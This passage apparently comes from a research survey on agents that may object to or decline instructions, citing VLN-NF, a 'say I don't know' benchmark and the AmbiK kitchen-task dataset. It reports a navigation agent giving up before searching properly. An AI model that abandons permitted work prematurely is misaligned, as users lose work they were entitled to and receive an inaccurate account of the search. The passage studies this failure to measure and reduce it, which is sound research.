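An agent that can object to an instruction may do so too readily. *VLN-NF* (2026) let a navigation agent report that its target wasn't there, and the agent sometimes gave up before it had searched properly. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) includes clear questions alongside ambiguous ones, so an agent can't do well by always declining to answer. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sorts them by whether they depend on personal preference, common sense or safety, because a robot should ask about some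 and settle others itself.
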